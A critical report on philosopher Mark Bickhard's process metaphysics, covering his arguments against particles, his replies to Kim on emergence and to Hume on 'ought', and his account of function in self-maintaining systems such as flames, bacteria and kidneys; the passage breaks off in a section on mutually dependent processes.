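# Mark Bickhard on process, emergence and normative function

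## Bickhard's problem and the case for processes over particles

Mark H. Bickhard is a philosopher and theoretical psychologist at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, where, according to Bickhard's *Vita* (2016), he has held a chair in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge since 1990. He wants to explain how things that can go wrong came to exist. A kidney can fail to filter blood. A frog can flick its tongue at a pebble tossed past it, and so be wrong about what it can eat. Shortly after the Big Bang there were only physical facts, and nothing could fail or err in this way. Functions and representations must therefore have come from things that had neither, and Bickhard thinks the usual picture of what the world consists of makes this impossible to understand. His fullest statement is *The Whole Person* (2025). In its preface he calls the system incomplete and presumes that it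 contains errors he does not yet know of.

A function is normative when something can perform it well or badly, and so can fail at it. Organization is the way parts or activities are related in space and time, and emergence is the appearance of new properties, with effects of their own, when a new organization comes about. Thermodynamic equilibrium is the state a system settles into when nothing flows in or out, where temperatures are even and there is no further net change. Cold coffee is close to equilibrium, while a living body stays away from it only as long as it keeps getting food and oxygen.

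Substance metaphysics and process metaphysics are rival accounts of what is basic. In a substance metaphysics, the basic things are stuffs or particles that exist independently and stay the same while their arrangement changes. In a process metaphysics, organized activity is basic, and a stable thing is a stable pattern in that activity.

In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard traces the substance view to a Greek puzzle. Parmenides argued that nothing can change, because for A to become B, A would have to vanish into nothingness and B come out of it, and nothingness does not exist. Empedocles answered with four elements that mix without altering, and Democritus with atoms that move without altering. Both explained apparent change while keeping something fixed underneath. Bickhard argues that this had serious consequences. Sameness became the default, so only change needed explaining. Nothing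 really new could appear, since earth, air, fire and water can mix forever without yielding a fifth element. And norms and meanings had no place among facts and causes, so later philosophers either accepted two realms, as Descartes did, or tried to make do with one. Emergence might rejoin the realms, but Empedocles and Democritus had designed their theories to exclude it.

### The lesson of phlogiston

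In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard gives historical, metaphysical and physical grounds for preferring process. The historical argument is an induction from cases in which scientists replaced a supposed substance with a process. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, but now explain it as combustion. Physicists replaced caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, with random motion. Biologists replaced vital fluid with a special kind of process far from equilibrium. In *Process Metaphysics*, Bickhard (2024) adds magnetism, once considered a fluid and now a field. Mind and norms have yet to undergo this change. Lundh (2025), in *Book review*, quotes a passage from Bickhard's book that even calls the history of science a history of such replacements.

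That is too strong. Chemists who gave up phlogiston also gained oxygen, which is clearly a substance, and the periodic table lists over a hundred elements where Empedocles had four. The heat example is weaker still, because heat as the random motion of molecules is close to what Democritus would have predicted from his view that the world is made of small moving bodies. Someone who believes in particles can accept all these replacements and say that each process consists of particles changing their arrangement.

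Bickhard concedes that wind, although a process, could be taken to be only gas molecules. He therefore tries to account for the world, including atoms, entirely in terms of processes, and to show that accounting for it in terms of particles raises serious problems. The historical record may give a psychologist some reason to try a process model of mind, but it cannot establish what underlies the processes.

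### Would particles ever meet?

The metaphysical argument starts from the nature of particulars. A particle may be bigger than another or have the same charge, but on the view Bickhard attacks, such relations don't make it what it is. One can conceive of a universe with a single particle in it. Bickhard says that in a universe made up only of such particles, each a point, they would have zero probability of ever hitting one another, so nothing would ever happen.

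He states the result without deriving it, but the derivation is short. If two points move in straight lines through three-dimensional space, then seen from one of them, the other moves in a fixed direction, and they meet only if that direction points exactly at the observer. Any single direction has probability zero if the possible directions are spread smoothly over a sphere. With more particles, the probability of any meeting is still zero, because even an endless list of pairs, each with probability zero, adds up to zero.

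So the claim assumes three dimensions (on a line, a fast point will catch a slow one ahead of it), a smooth spread of starting conditions, and points that interact only by contact. Even with these assumptions, collisions are only improbable, but Bickhard goes on to say that nothing *could* happen.

The doubtful assumption is that particles must touch to interact. Newton's planets attract each other across empty space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Field Theory*, distant particles in a world containing only particles can interact only by such action at a distance. Many physicists dislike the idea, and instantaneous action conflicts with special relativity, but action at a distance is not incoherent, since in the 1940s John Wheeler and Richard Feynman worked out an electrodynamics in which charges act directly on one another, with no independent field between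 them. Bickhard's 2024 paper extends the zero probability of particles hitting each other to their interacting at all, and the geometry does not support that. A particle could be capable of existing alone and still attract any other particle that happened to exist. Bickhard might answer that a force that varies with distance already makes relations matter to what happens. That seems right, but it is a different argument from the one about points missing each other.

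Giving the particles some size makes collisions possible, but Bickhard (2010) argues in *Some Consequences (and Enablings) of Process Metaphysics* that it creates other problems. If an extended particle can change shape, it seems to have parts, so it is unclear why one should call it fundamental. If it is perfectly rigid, a push on one side reaches the other side instantly, which special relativity forbids. He adds that collisions alone would hardly explain why there are different kinds of interaction, such as gravity and electromagnetism. In *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2015), he also asks how bodies that can only bump into each other could attract each other.

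The point about rigidity is sound physics, but it isn't pure metaphysics, because it would not hold in a universe without a speed limit. The point about changing shape assumes that whatever deforms has parts. Some metaphysicians deny this because they accept "extended simples", things with size but no parts.

Most people with some school physics hold neither of these views. They think of particles that act on one another through fields. Bickhard calls this a reasonable approximation, though strictly false, and says that anyone who accepts it already accepts most of what he wants. A point particle can take part in an organization but has none of its own, whereas a field is necessarily organized. A magnetic field's effect on a compass, for example, depends on how the field's strength and direction vary from place to place. Anyone who accepts that fields have causal power must therefore accept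 that organization does too. Bickhard needs this premise against Jaegwon Kim, who argued that all causal power belongs to the basic particles.

This is the best part of the metaphysical case because it assumes so little, but it doesn't clearly show that fields are *processes*. The field of a magnet lying on a table is organized, yet it doesn't change while the magnet lies there. Bickhard answers that a field is never just a set of values at an instant, since the values must obey differential equations that link them through time. But the positions of Newton's particles also obey differential equations in time, and few would conclude that those particles are processes. A field also has a systematic dependence between neighbouring places, which is a form of organization whether or not the field changes.

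### Quantum fields and the guitar string

Bickhard's physical argument is that our best physics has no particles in it. In the simplest application of quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, physicists break the electromagnetic field into modes, each a pattern of vibration with its own frequency, and treat every mode as a quantum oscillator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this case. A mode with angular frequency ω can then only have energy ħω(n + ½), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Physicists call n the number of photons in the mode. For Bickhard, n counts steps in the excitation of a field, and the mathematics doesn't require little bodies. A guitar string also vibrates only in certain discrete ways, and Bickhard remarks that "there are no guitar sound particles".

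The comparison between a vibrating string and a quantum field is looser than he makes it sound. On the string, the whole numbers come from the fixed ends and label the patterns of vibration, each of which can have any loudness. In the quantum field, what corresponds to loudness increases in steps, and the steps come from the algebra of quantum theory. Still, being countable isn't enough to make something a particle, since the crests of a standing wave can be counted and nobody takes them for particles. A particle should presumably also have a location and its own identity.

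The theorem that Bickhard cites most often concerns whether anything in the theory can have a location. Hans Halvorson and Rob Clifton proved it in 2002, building on David Malament's 1996 result. The theorem assumes that each region of space has a mathematical operator that gives the probability of finding the system there. It also needs some further assumptions, several of which *Achronal localization and representation of the causal logic from a conserved current* (2025) lists: the operators for separate regions add up, energy has a lowest value, and the operators for regions that no light signal can connect commute, which is the usual mathematical expression of causal independence. *Spatial Localization of Relativistic Quantum Systems* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that, under such assumptions, the operators are trivial, which means they carry no information about where anything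 is.

Doreen Fraser's 2008 argument against particles is based on counting rather than location. Free fields, which do not interact, have an operator that counts quanta. Fraser argued that the mathematical representation of an interacting system is not equivalent to that of a free one and supports no such count. Jonathan Bain had defended a particle notion on the ground that experimenters take their data long before or after a collision, when interactions are negligible and quanta can be counted. Fraser finds this ad hoc because it leaves nothing to count in between. Bain later replied that a total count would require an absolute structure of space and time, and that nobody should demand this of a relativistic theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the exchange, neither side concedes.

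Fields have similar problems, which is a difficulty for Bickhard. David Baker pointed out in 2009 that one leading field interpretation of quantum field theory uses a space of states mathematically equivalent to the one in which physicists count free quanta, so Fraser's objection applies there too. Paul Teller had complained earlier that a quantum field assigns each point an operator covering a whole range of possible values, whereas a proper field would assign it one definite value.

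Recent work has not settled the matter. Sebens (2022), in *The Fundamentality of Fields*, treats the choice between particles and fields as an open question and favors fields, partly because photons have no particle wave functions. *The localization problem* (2025) distinguishes rejecting particles from giving up localization altogether, since it is hard to say what a measurement is if nothing happens in a particular place. According to *Photon localization* (2026), some of the no-go theorems still appear to contradict one another. Healey (2026), in *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics*, finds no agreement on what quantum field theories are about. He proposes that these theories have no physical ontology of their own, and that physicists use them to work out what to expect of events described in other terms. If Healey is right, Bickhard cannot derive a metaphysics of either particles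 or processes from quantum field theory.

However, the classical particle, a countable individual with a definite location, is hard to defend. In the September 2026 revision of the encyclopedia's entry *Quantum Field Theory*, Kuhlmann (2026) still calls the particle interpretation problematic. Bickhard's negative conclusion has good support, although "there are no particles" is a stronger claim than the literature supports.

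Bickhard writes that quantum field theory is incomplete and cannot be fully correct, and in *The Interactivist Model* he thinks it likely that physicists will one day overturn it. He denies that they could return to particles even then, because any successor must accommodate non-local interactions, activity in the vacuum, and the lack of a consistent definition of particle detection for accelerating observers. This argument is persuasive against small, self-contained bodies that act only where they are, but less so against particles in general, since David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics has particles that have definite positions and are guided non-locally by a wave. Bickhard would presumably reply that anyone who accepts the wave grants his point about organization, and the 2010 paper's remark about hybrids of particles and fields helps him most here.

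### From "no particles" to "process"

In a note to *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard admits that rival proposals exist but claims an "overwhelming consensus" for a "non-particle process perspective". This phrase combines two claims. Many philosophers of physics would accept the "non-particle" part, but far fewer have accepted the "process" part, and there are several other alternatives to particles.

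One could treat the field as a substance. Bickhard comes close to this when he writes that there is only one field, everywhere and at all times, and in that sense only one root "object". A field that is always there while its excitations come and go resembles the unchanging stuff of Empedocles. Bickhard's defence is that a field is entirely relational. He argues this against David Lewis, who pictured the world as something like a dot-matrix image, made of separate points with local qualities and distances between them. Bickhard replies that a point cut off from its neighbours is not an element of space-time at all, and that no field equation would apply to a field that pointed in a random direction at every point. This is a strong reply to Lewis, but a weaker one to someone who believes in a single extended substance with all those relations inside it.

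Tropes are another candidate. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as this electron's charge rather than charge in general, and trope theorists hold that the world is made of bundles of tropes. Bickhard addresses the view in one sentence of a note, saying that such alternatives have serious problems of their own and referring the reader to Johanna Seibt and Francesco Maria Ferrari.

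Structural realists hold that relations are what physics really captures. Glick suggests in *The Ontology of Quantum Field Theory* that, if they are right, we should expect the dispute over particles and fields to persist. Bickhard is nearly a structural realist, since he describes the world as relations at every level. But he takes processes to be basic, and a process is something that happens, which a structure need not be.

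The difference may not matter much for emergence. Bickhard needs organization to affect what happens, and people who believe in fields or structures can accept that. Physics gives little direct support to his further claim that activity is basic. One of the five reasons he gave for process in 2010 is the models it makes possible. I think that reason should get most of the weight, so a fair reader should wait to see whether the models of function and representation are any good.

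### What needs explaining now

Bickhard acknowledges that adopting a process view creates a problem of explanation. For Democritus, atoms persist by nature. If everything is activity, however, permanence rather than change needs explaining. Bickhard calls this a promissory note, because anyone who believes in process has to account for the stones, tables and atoms that made substance seem obvious. His answer begins with the idea that activity can keep changing while its organization stays the same.

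A process metaphysician must also account for the boundaries and number of things. A stone has a surface where one can push it and lift it away from its surroundings, but a brush fire does not. If two fires merge and later separate, Bickhard doubts that there must be a fact about how many there were. He asks why there are cells and individuals at all, when the living world might have been one continuous soup of enzymes. A process metaphysician therefore cannot assume that a kidney, or the animal around it, is one thing that lasts from one day to the next.

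## Can organization have causal power? The replies to Kim and Hume

Even if a kidney counts as one lasting thing, it might do nothing that its particles don't already do. "The kidney failed" would then only be a way of talking about particles. Something is epiphenomenal when it is real, or seems real, but makes no causal difference. The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim gave two arguments that all emergent properties are epiphenomenal. Bickhard has to answer them to claim that functions and failures affect what happens.

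### Kim's two arguments

The better-known one is the pre-emption argument. It uses supervenience, a relation in which nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs in its base. Suppose that thirst causes an intention to drink. Campbell and Bickhard (2010), in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, set out Kim's reasoning with letters. Applied to thirst, it goes like this:

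1. Thirst has a physical base, some state of the brain that is sufficient for it. The intention has a physical base too, and cannot occur without one.
2. So thirst can cause the intention only by causing the intention's base. Philosophers call this downward causation, because a higher-level property changes something at a lower level.
3. The base of thirst is sufficient for thirst, and thirst is supposedly sufficient for the base of the intention. The base of thirst is therefore sufficient for the base of the intention.
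4. The physical world is causally closed: someone tracing the causes of a physical event never has to look outside it.
5. Thirst therefore has no work left to do, unless the intention has two sufficient causes.

One can repeat the argument for the brain state and its molecules, and so on down to the basic particles, which have no lower level to do the causing instead.

The causal regularities argument is simpler. Kim grants that particles that start in different arrangements reliably end up in different places, so a new arrangement can bring a new regularity. But he thinks it can never bring a new causal power, because the arrangement is only the setting in which the particles act. For example, billiard balls racked in a triangle scatter differently from balls in a row, but the triangle itself doesn't hit anything.

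Bickhard replies that Kim has assumed what he set out to prove. Kim starts from the premise that only particles can have causal power, which rules out organization, where emergence is supposed to happen. Bickhard also thinks the premise is false, since fields, like all processes, act partly through their organization. *Process Metaphysics* concludes that organization must be able to have causal power, since otherwise nothing would. Campbell and Bickhard turn this into a reductio, arguing that if being a configuration makes something epiphenomenal, then everything is epiphenomenal.

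This is a good answer to the causal regularities argument. Bickhard holds that it also defeats the pre-emption argument, because he thinks the second depends on the first. That is less clear, because none of the five steps above refers to particles. They require only that the base be sufficient for what happens next, whatever the base consists of.

### What belongs in the base?

Kim worried that if the powers of each level belong to the level below, and there is no lowest level, then causation drains away and nothing causes anything. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), he tried to stop this "causal drain" by leaving relations out of the base. The base then contains the parts and their properties, while the way the parts are arranged belongs to the whole. The powers of that arrangement cannot drain into the base because they were never part of it.

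Bickhard objects that a definition can't establish that much. Nothing in physics settles whether relations should be included, and if they are, Kim's causal regularities argument applies as before. Campbell and Bickhard also find Kim inconsistent, because his argument for supervenience compares two wholes with the same parts in the same structure, but his definition of supervenience omits the structure.

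Kim therefore faces a dilemma. If he leaves relations out of the base, the base is not sufficient for the higher-level property, since a proton and an electron a light year apart do not make a hydrogen atom. If he includes relations, the base may be sufficient, but he loses his protection against causal drain.

Kim could reply in two ways. He could say that there is a lowest level. According to Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, he relied on the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, to supply one. Bickhard answers that nobody knows whether there is a lowest level, and that it is unsettling for a metaphysical theory to make sense only if there is. Or Kim could say, as he did in 1998, that the higher-level property is the configuration itself. Its causal power then neither drains to a lower level nor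 gets pre-empted, because the property doesn't compete with itself. This is a form of reductionism, but it gives configurations causal power, which is most of what Bickhard wanted.

Campbell and Bickhard want to establish more than this, and some of their further arguments are weak. They say that a configuration is a property of a set, that a set of apples is not an apple, and that one can neither affirm nor deny physical properties of a set of physical things. But a hydrogen atom isn't a set in the logician's sense. A bag of apples has a weight even if the set of those apples doesn't, and Campbell and Bickhard allow that large things have mass. They also object that the same mental property can have different physical bases, so the property is not sufficient for its base. That is true, but Kim's argument requires only that the base be sufficient for the property.

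They treat downward causation as an established fact and dispute only how to understand it. Anxiety, for instance, raises blood pressure. In experiments, the psychologist David McClelland showed people a film of Mother Teresa to arouse feelings of affection, and afterwards they had more of an antibody in their saliva. Kim could accept these findings but would say that the feeling has a base in the brain and that this base changed the saliva. No experiment of this kind can show otherwise.

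### The longest pencil and the frozen flame

Bickhard also argues that supervenience fails for the cases he cares about. He borrows an example from Paul Teller, in which a pencil is the longest in its box until someone drops in a longer one. The pencil loses that property although none of its molecules has changed, so the property did not supervene on its molecules. This matters little for a pencil, but a flame depends on the same kind of relation, since it exists only while it is hotter than its surroundings. If the air around a candle became as hot as the flame, the flow of air would stop and the flame would go out.

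He also imagines keeping all the atoms in and around a candle flame where they are, but giving them random momenta or stopping them altogether. There would be no flame. A flame also doesn't keep the same atoms for long, because it consists in wax vapour and oxygen flowing in and waste gases flowing out. So a flame, like an animal, lacks the more or less fixed stock of atoms that a rock's properties can supervene on.

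The frozen flame refutes supervenience only if the base includes the positions of atoms but not their motion, though this is this report's assessment and not a published critic's objection. Physicists have always included both, since nobody can predict where a ball will go from its position alone. If the base includes momenta, the frozen flame and the burning flame have different bases, so they are not a counterexample to supervenience. The turnover of atoms doesn't refute supervenience either, because supervenience concerns what is there at each moment and does not require the same atoms to be there later.

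The pencil is a better example because the change was outside it. A physicalist can answer by enlarging the supervenience base to include the whole box, or the air around the candle. Campbell and Bickhard reply that no one can say where to stop. The boundary of a flame could enclose just the hottest region, all of the visible glow, the candle as well, or a cubic metre of air. That leaves only the whole universe as a stopping point, but in an earlier draft they agree with Kim that this makes supervenience too weak to explain anything. Two universes that differ by one distant hydrogen atom could then differ completely in who is conscious.

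So supervenience on a thing's own parts is false for flames and animals, and supervenience on everything is uninformative. But the pre-emption argument needs only *some* physical state sufficient for the effect, and that state can have a vague boundary. If the air in the room helps keep a flame alight, Kim can count the air as part of the cause.

### The whole field as the base

Kim's argument can therefore be made without assuming particles. The base can be the entire field, with all its organization, over the relevant region. If the state of that field is sufficient for what happens next, it is unclear what the kidney itself contributes causally.

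Campbell and Bickhard reply that a physicalist who puts organization in the base has conceded everything. Mossio and colleagues, largely sympathetic philosophers of biology, disagree. They write that Kim's argument applies "more cogently" once relations are in the base, because a whole just is its parts in their configuration and so can't have powers beyond those of the configured parts. They instead defend emergence relative to something else. A wheel, for example, can do things that neither half a wheel, nor a heap of the same molecules, nor anything around it can do. They accept that this definition makes every chemical bond emergent.

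Mossio and colleagues also give up the idea that a whole acts on its own parts. When someone heats a pan of liquid from below, the liquid can form Bénard cells, regions in which billions of molecules roll together. Mossio and colleagues argue that the description of each molecule already includes its relations to the others, so saying that the cell also makes the molecule roll counts the same thing twice. In their view, the cell acts on molecules outside it by drawing them in. Their account suits Bickhard's flame well, since a flame pulls in oxygen that is not yet part of it.

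A further difficulty, which Mossio and colleagues do not raise, is that field equations are local. In classical electromagnetism, how the field changes at a point depends on the field and any currents in the immediate neighbourhood of that point. Someone could therefore grant that organization has causal power but hold that only very small-scale organization has it, and that the kidney is the sum of countless small patterns. Bickhard's argument shows that organization as such is not powerless, but it doesn't show that large-scale organization has any power of its own.

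Campbell and Bickhard's best answer is that no scale is privileged. In a superconductor, a metal that carries current without resistance, quantum effects extend across a piece large enough to hold. This rules out a general ban on large-scale causes. However, a kidney filters blood by pressure, membranes and chemistry, and we can explain how it does so without a quantum state that spans the whole organ.

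Kim was arguing against views like those of the British emergentists of the early twentieth century, among them C. D. Broad and C. Lloyd Morgan, who held that some new organizations come with new laws that no one could derive from the laws of the parts. Bickhard doesn't hold such a view. Campbell and Bickhard say that an emergent property has to be new but may still be explainable from the lower level. Kim after 1998 could agree, and would call the property physical. Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Bickhard is right that organization makes a causal difference, but he has not shown that it makes a difference that the laws and the complete physical state don't already determine, and he doesn't seem to need such a difference.

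In *On Emergence, Again*, Ferrari and Bickhard (2023) criticize a related position, Jessica Wilson's "weak" emergence, in which a higher-level property has some of the causal powers of its base and no others. They argue that this either breaks causal closure or merely stipulates how to describe things. One could raise the same objection against Bickhard. If the kidney's organization adds something to the complete state of the field, closure fails, and if it adds nothing, "emergent" looks like just a description. He would presumably reply that the organization was part of the physical state all along, and that closure fails only at the smallest scale. That is a reasonable answer, but Wilson could give a similar one.

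Other philosophers dispute Kim's premises without adopting Bickhard's ontology. Zhok (2019), in *Making room for emergence*, argues that Kim was not justified in using causal closure as he did, or in using the principle that a higher-level property inherits its powers from its base. Cordovil, Santos and Symons (2023), in *Reconciling Ontic Structural Realism and Ontological Emergence*, argue that a world of structures is compatible with emergence, and that denying emergence in such a world requires separate assumptions about closure. If they are right, giving up particles removes one reason for rejecting emergence but does not settle the argument about closure.

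### Emergence everywhere

Bickhard has changed his mind about how special emergence is. *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, an earlier paper, ties emergence to higher levels and suggests distinguishing it by the kind of non-linear interaction involved, in which effects don't simply add up. By 2015 he no longer required levels. He thinks the idea of levels comes from picturing the world as things made of smaller things, a picture that doesn't fit bodies. For example, it's unclear whether the circulatory system is above or below the kidneys, since the kidneys themselves contain capillaries. Since organization doesn't have to come in layers, emergence doesn't require them.

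Emergence is therefore everywhere, because every new organization has new properties. Bickhard's examples include rocks, tables and temperature, and being the longest pencil also counts. Some of these properties have effects and many don't. He calls the mere possibility of emergence "almost trivial", and leaves the interesting cases to detailed models. This makes emergence easy to believe in, but calling a function emergent then explains very little about it.

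Bitbol (2007), in *Ontology, Matter and Emergence*, agrees with Bickhard that if the world consists of particles with their own properties, reductionism is right. Temperature would then be only the average motion of molecules as a crude instrument registers it, and chaos would show only that we can't measure starting conditions well enough to predict the outcome. He also agrees that quantum physics undermines the idea of such particles. Bickhard concludes that organization is real at every scale, but Bitbol concludes that no level is real in itself, so the higher levels are no less real than the lower. Bitbol (2012), in *Downward causation without foundations*, calls emergent levels objective in Kant's sense, meaning that they are not illusions, though our ways of gaining access to the world help to constitute them.

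Bitbol's position is more cautious about physics, and it avoids the question of which patterns have powers of their own. It helps less with Bickhard's original question about where failure came from, because kidneys were failing long before anyone had access to them. A Kantian can reply that the distant past is objective in the same sense as everything else, but Bickhard wants failure to depend on the animal rather than on whoever studies it.

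### Getting "ought" from "is"

Even if organization has causal power, it might produce only more facts and no norms. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that writers on morals slide from what is to what ought to be, and that it "seems altogether inconceivable" how one could deduce the second from the first. He didn't spell out an argument, so Bickhard supplies one. A valid conclusion can contain a new term only if that term can be defined using terms in the premises. Factual premises contain no normative terms. So if we replace every defined word in the conclusion with its definition, as we might replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", only factual terms remain, and "ought" either disappears or was never legitimate.

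Bickhard sees the same pattern in Hume's argument as in Democritus's atoms. He argues that if new terms can only be combinations of old ones, Hume's argument rules out emergence in general.

Bickhard replies that not all definitions work by substitution. Around 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert gave axioms for geometry without first saying what points and lines are. The axiom "two Xs determine a Y" is true if the Xs are points and the Y is the line through them. It is also true if the Xs are lines and the Y is the point where they cross, provided that parallel lines meet at infinity. The axioms "implicitly define" whatever satisfies them, and no phrase can be substituted for "X". Bickhard concludes that Hume's argument fails because it depends on substitution.

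A logician might object with Beth's theorem, which says that in ordinary first-order logic, if a theory fixes what a term applies to once the other terms are settled, then the term can be explicitly defined using those other terms. Bickhard answers that this fails in other settings, such as when only finite structures are considered. He is right. If the first person in a queue has a hat, and exactly one of any two neighbours has a hat, these rules settle who has a hat, namely every other person. But no first-order formula that mentions only who is ahead of whom picks out those people in queues of every length.

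But the hat example doesn't help with "ought", because the order of the queue settles who has a hat, so the new term adds nothing to the facts about the queue. Hilbert's axioms have the opposite problem, because they leave open what the Xs are. A term that could apply to points or to lines isn't yet about anything in particular, and an "ought" introduced in that way might not be about what anything should do. These two objections are this report's own assessment and have no published source.

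Bickhard also says that Hume's conclusion can't follow without the assumption about substitution, and this seems to be wrong. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that valid conclusions often contain new terms. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Gerhard Schurz, whose 1997 book Bickhard cites, proved for a wide range of logics that when an "ought" enters in this way, one can replace whatever it governs with anything else and the inference remains valid. That is enough for Hume's conclusion, without any claim about definitions. The result holds only for logics without a bridge principle, which is an axiom linking what is the case to what ought to be. An implicit definition of "ought" in factual terms would be such an axiom, and the dispute would then be about why anyone should accept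 it.

Bickhard could have avoided much of this by pointing out that Hume was writing about deductions, whereas emergence happens in the world. A norm might come into existence without anyone being able to deduce it, just as water existed before anyone studied chemistry. He calls his reply "brush-clearing" and claims only that implicit definition makes it *possible* to introduce a term such as "ought" validly. He then proposes, as a bridge from "is" to "ought", that whatever helps a system to persist has succeeded for that system.

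## How function arises in systems that maintain themselves

Some things, such as atoms, persist without any help. An atom keeps its organization unless something hits it with enough energy to break it up, which happens inside stars but not in a table. Bickhard calls this energy-well stability. The atom is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which stays there unless something knocks it over the rim. An atom would persist even if it were sealed off from the rest of the universe.

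A candle flame sealed in a jar soon goes out, because it is far from equilibrium and depends on the flows through it. An atom needs no such flows and lasts until something destroys it. In *Process Metaphysics*, Bickhard argues that this physical asymmetry underlies the asymmetry between functioning well and functioning badly.

### From a pan of water to a bacterium

Bénard cells, which organize themselves in a heated pan of water, are also far from equilibrium, but only the burner sustains them, and they do nothing to keep it lit. Chemists study similar self-organization in vats, where it depends entirely on pumps that supply a steady flow of reactants.

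A candle flame helps to keep itself burning. Its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, melts wax so that it can climb the wick, and turns the wax in the wick into vapour that burns. Hot gas rises from the flame, carrying off waste and drawing in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls a system self-maintenant if it contributes to the conditions for its own persistence. The flame provides only some of these conditions, since it did not make the candle, and convection also needs air and gravity.

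A flame that is running out of wax can only keep burning. Bickhard imagines a science-fiction flame that looks for a new candle when the old one gets low. His real example, taken from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is a bacterium that swims while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Tumbling points it in a new direction, so it can try again. Bickhard calls the bacterium recursively self-maintenant because it keeps up its self-maintenance by switching between ways of doing so as conditions change. In fact, real bacteria tumble from time to time whichever way they are heading, but they do so less often when the sugar is increasing, so they still change their behaviour as conditions change.

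To switch in this way, the bacterium must detect some difference between heading up the gradient and heading down it. It must be capable of at least two activities, and what it detects must be able to switch it from one to the other. It also needs infrastructure, by which Bickhard means parts that are themselves processes but change so slowly that they can count as fixed while the bacterium swims and tumbles. He mentions cell walls and microtubules. Most bacteria have no microtubules, so the rotary motors that turn their flagella would have been a better example. He calls the maintenance of this infrastructure "metabolism."

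A thermostat also detects a difference and switches between two settings, and its casing outlasts each switch. But neither setting keeps the thermostat in existence, and it would last just as well in a cold house. A system that switches is therefore recursively self-maintenant only if it switches between ways of maintaining itself.

In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* (2004), Bickhard adds a case between the flame and the bacterium. A cell could live by "burning" sulfur and do nothing else. It would have complex machinery for directing energy, but no way of detecting conditions and no alternative ways of acting. The flame, the sulfur cell and the bacterium have increasing grades of autonomy, the ability of a system to maintain itself in accommodation to its environment. Bickhard credits this grading to "Autonomy, Function, and Representation", which his list *Publications Chronologically*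 places in a 2000 special journal issue on artificial life and autonomous systems. In *The Interactivist Model*, he adds that the hierarchy has no top and is only partially ordered, so there may be no answer to whether an oak is more autonomous than a herring.

### Serving a function

Bickhard says that something serves a function for a far-from-equilibrium system when it contributes to that system's persistence. Convection serves a function for a flame, and the heart's pumping serves one for an animal, but the sound of the heartbeat doesn't. Unlike the etiological account, which depends on past selection, this definition depends only on what is happening now. The heart of an animal just assembled in a laboratory would therefore serve a function as soon as it began pumping.

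Something serves a function only relative to a system. A parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host. Bickhard does not think there is a further question about whether the heartbeat is functional in itself.

A contribution can also fall short, which Bickhard counts as failure. If someone throws water on a candle, the flame may still give off some heat for a moment, but not enough to keep the wax vapour burning. Whether the contribution succeeds or fails has effects, because a room with a flame differs from a room without one. Bickhard can therefore say that function in this sense is not epiphenomenal.

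One may wonder why a flame that goes out has failed and not merely stopped. In a note to *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard says that he does not regard stability as normative in itself, but only as the property relative to which contributions are useful. He therefore need not think it good that a flame, or a parasite, exists. This makes his claim much easier to accept, but it also makes the norm weaker than "supposed to" might suggest. A contribution is useful in much the same sense that oil is good for an engine, whether or not anyone should be driving the car.

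Bickhard's distinction between kinds of stability gives a reason to deny that paint serves a function for an iron gate, even though it helps the gate persist. Paint keeps air and water away from the iron, and a gate sealed off from its surroundings would need no paint. A flame would go out if it were sealed off, because it depends on its surroundings. This physical difference is real, but it is less obvious that it gives flames norms that gates lack.

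### Having a function

A kidney that has stopped filtering blood no longer serves that function, but it is still supposed to filter blood. So Bickhard also has to explain what it is to *have* a function.

Bickhard uses the idea of a functional presupposition, a condition that must hold for a process to succeed. A bacterium's swimming presupposes that there is food ahead, and most living things presuppose that there is enough oxygen around them. An organism does not have to represent these conditions or be able to detect them.

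For Bickhard, the important presuppositions are those that other parts of the same organism must satisfy. Cells can get food and oxygen only if blood circulates, and blood can circulate only if something in the heart's place pumps it. The heart has the function of pumping because the rest of the body presupposes that something there will pump. Likewise, the other organs work properly only if something in the kidney's place filters the blood. If the kidney fails, they still depend on filtered blood, so the kidney still has the function of filtering it, even though it isn't performing that function.

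Bickhard calls a function *proper* when the processes that presuppose it are embryological or metabolic, that is, when the presupposition is part of the animal's biological "design". He puts "design" in quotation marks because he doesn't mean that anyone designed the animal.

In this account, serving a function comes before having one, so something can serve a function that it doesn't have. A dialysis machine filters blood, although nothing in the patient's body developed so as to depend on a machine. The functions a part has depend on the processes that presuppose it, and those processes may change.

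Kidney transplants show how much the definition relies on location. Surgeons usually leave the old kidneys in place and put the new one lower in the abdomen. The new kidney filters blood there, so "location" must mean something like a place in the circulation, or the new kidney would not have that function. The status of the old kidneys is then unclear. The other organs no longer depend on them for filtered blood, so they seem to have lost their function, but a doctor would say that they still have it and have failed. Bickhard could perhaps appeal to the embryological processes that presupposed the old kidneys, but in an adult patient those finished long ago.

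Bickhard raised some hard cases in *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*. A kidney full of cysts is presumably still a kidney, but it is harder to say whether a cancerous mass in the same place is one, or the scar tissue where a kidney used to be. At that time he held that functions belong to types of organ, so even a heart that pumps badly has the function of pumping. He left open how to decide what belongs to which type, and pointed out that the etiological account has the same problem, because it must decide whether an organ is of the same type as its ancestors. His later emphasis on location helps, because one can say that the body lacks the filtering it needs in that place without first deciding whether scar tissue is a kidney.

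### Three processes that need one another

Organs depend on one another. The heart needs the kidney, for example, and the kidney needs the blood that the heart sends it. Christensen and Bickhard start from this mutual dependence in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002). They call a system cohesive when it interacts with its surroundings as a causally integrated whole. A cohesive system is autonomous when it does work that helps produce the conditions for its own cohesion.

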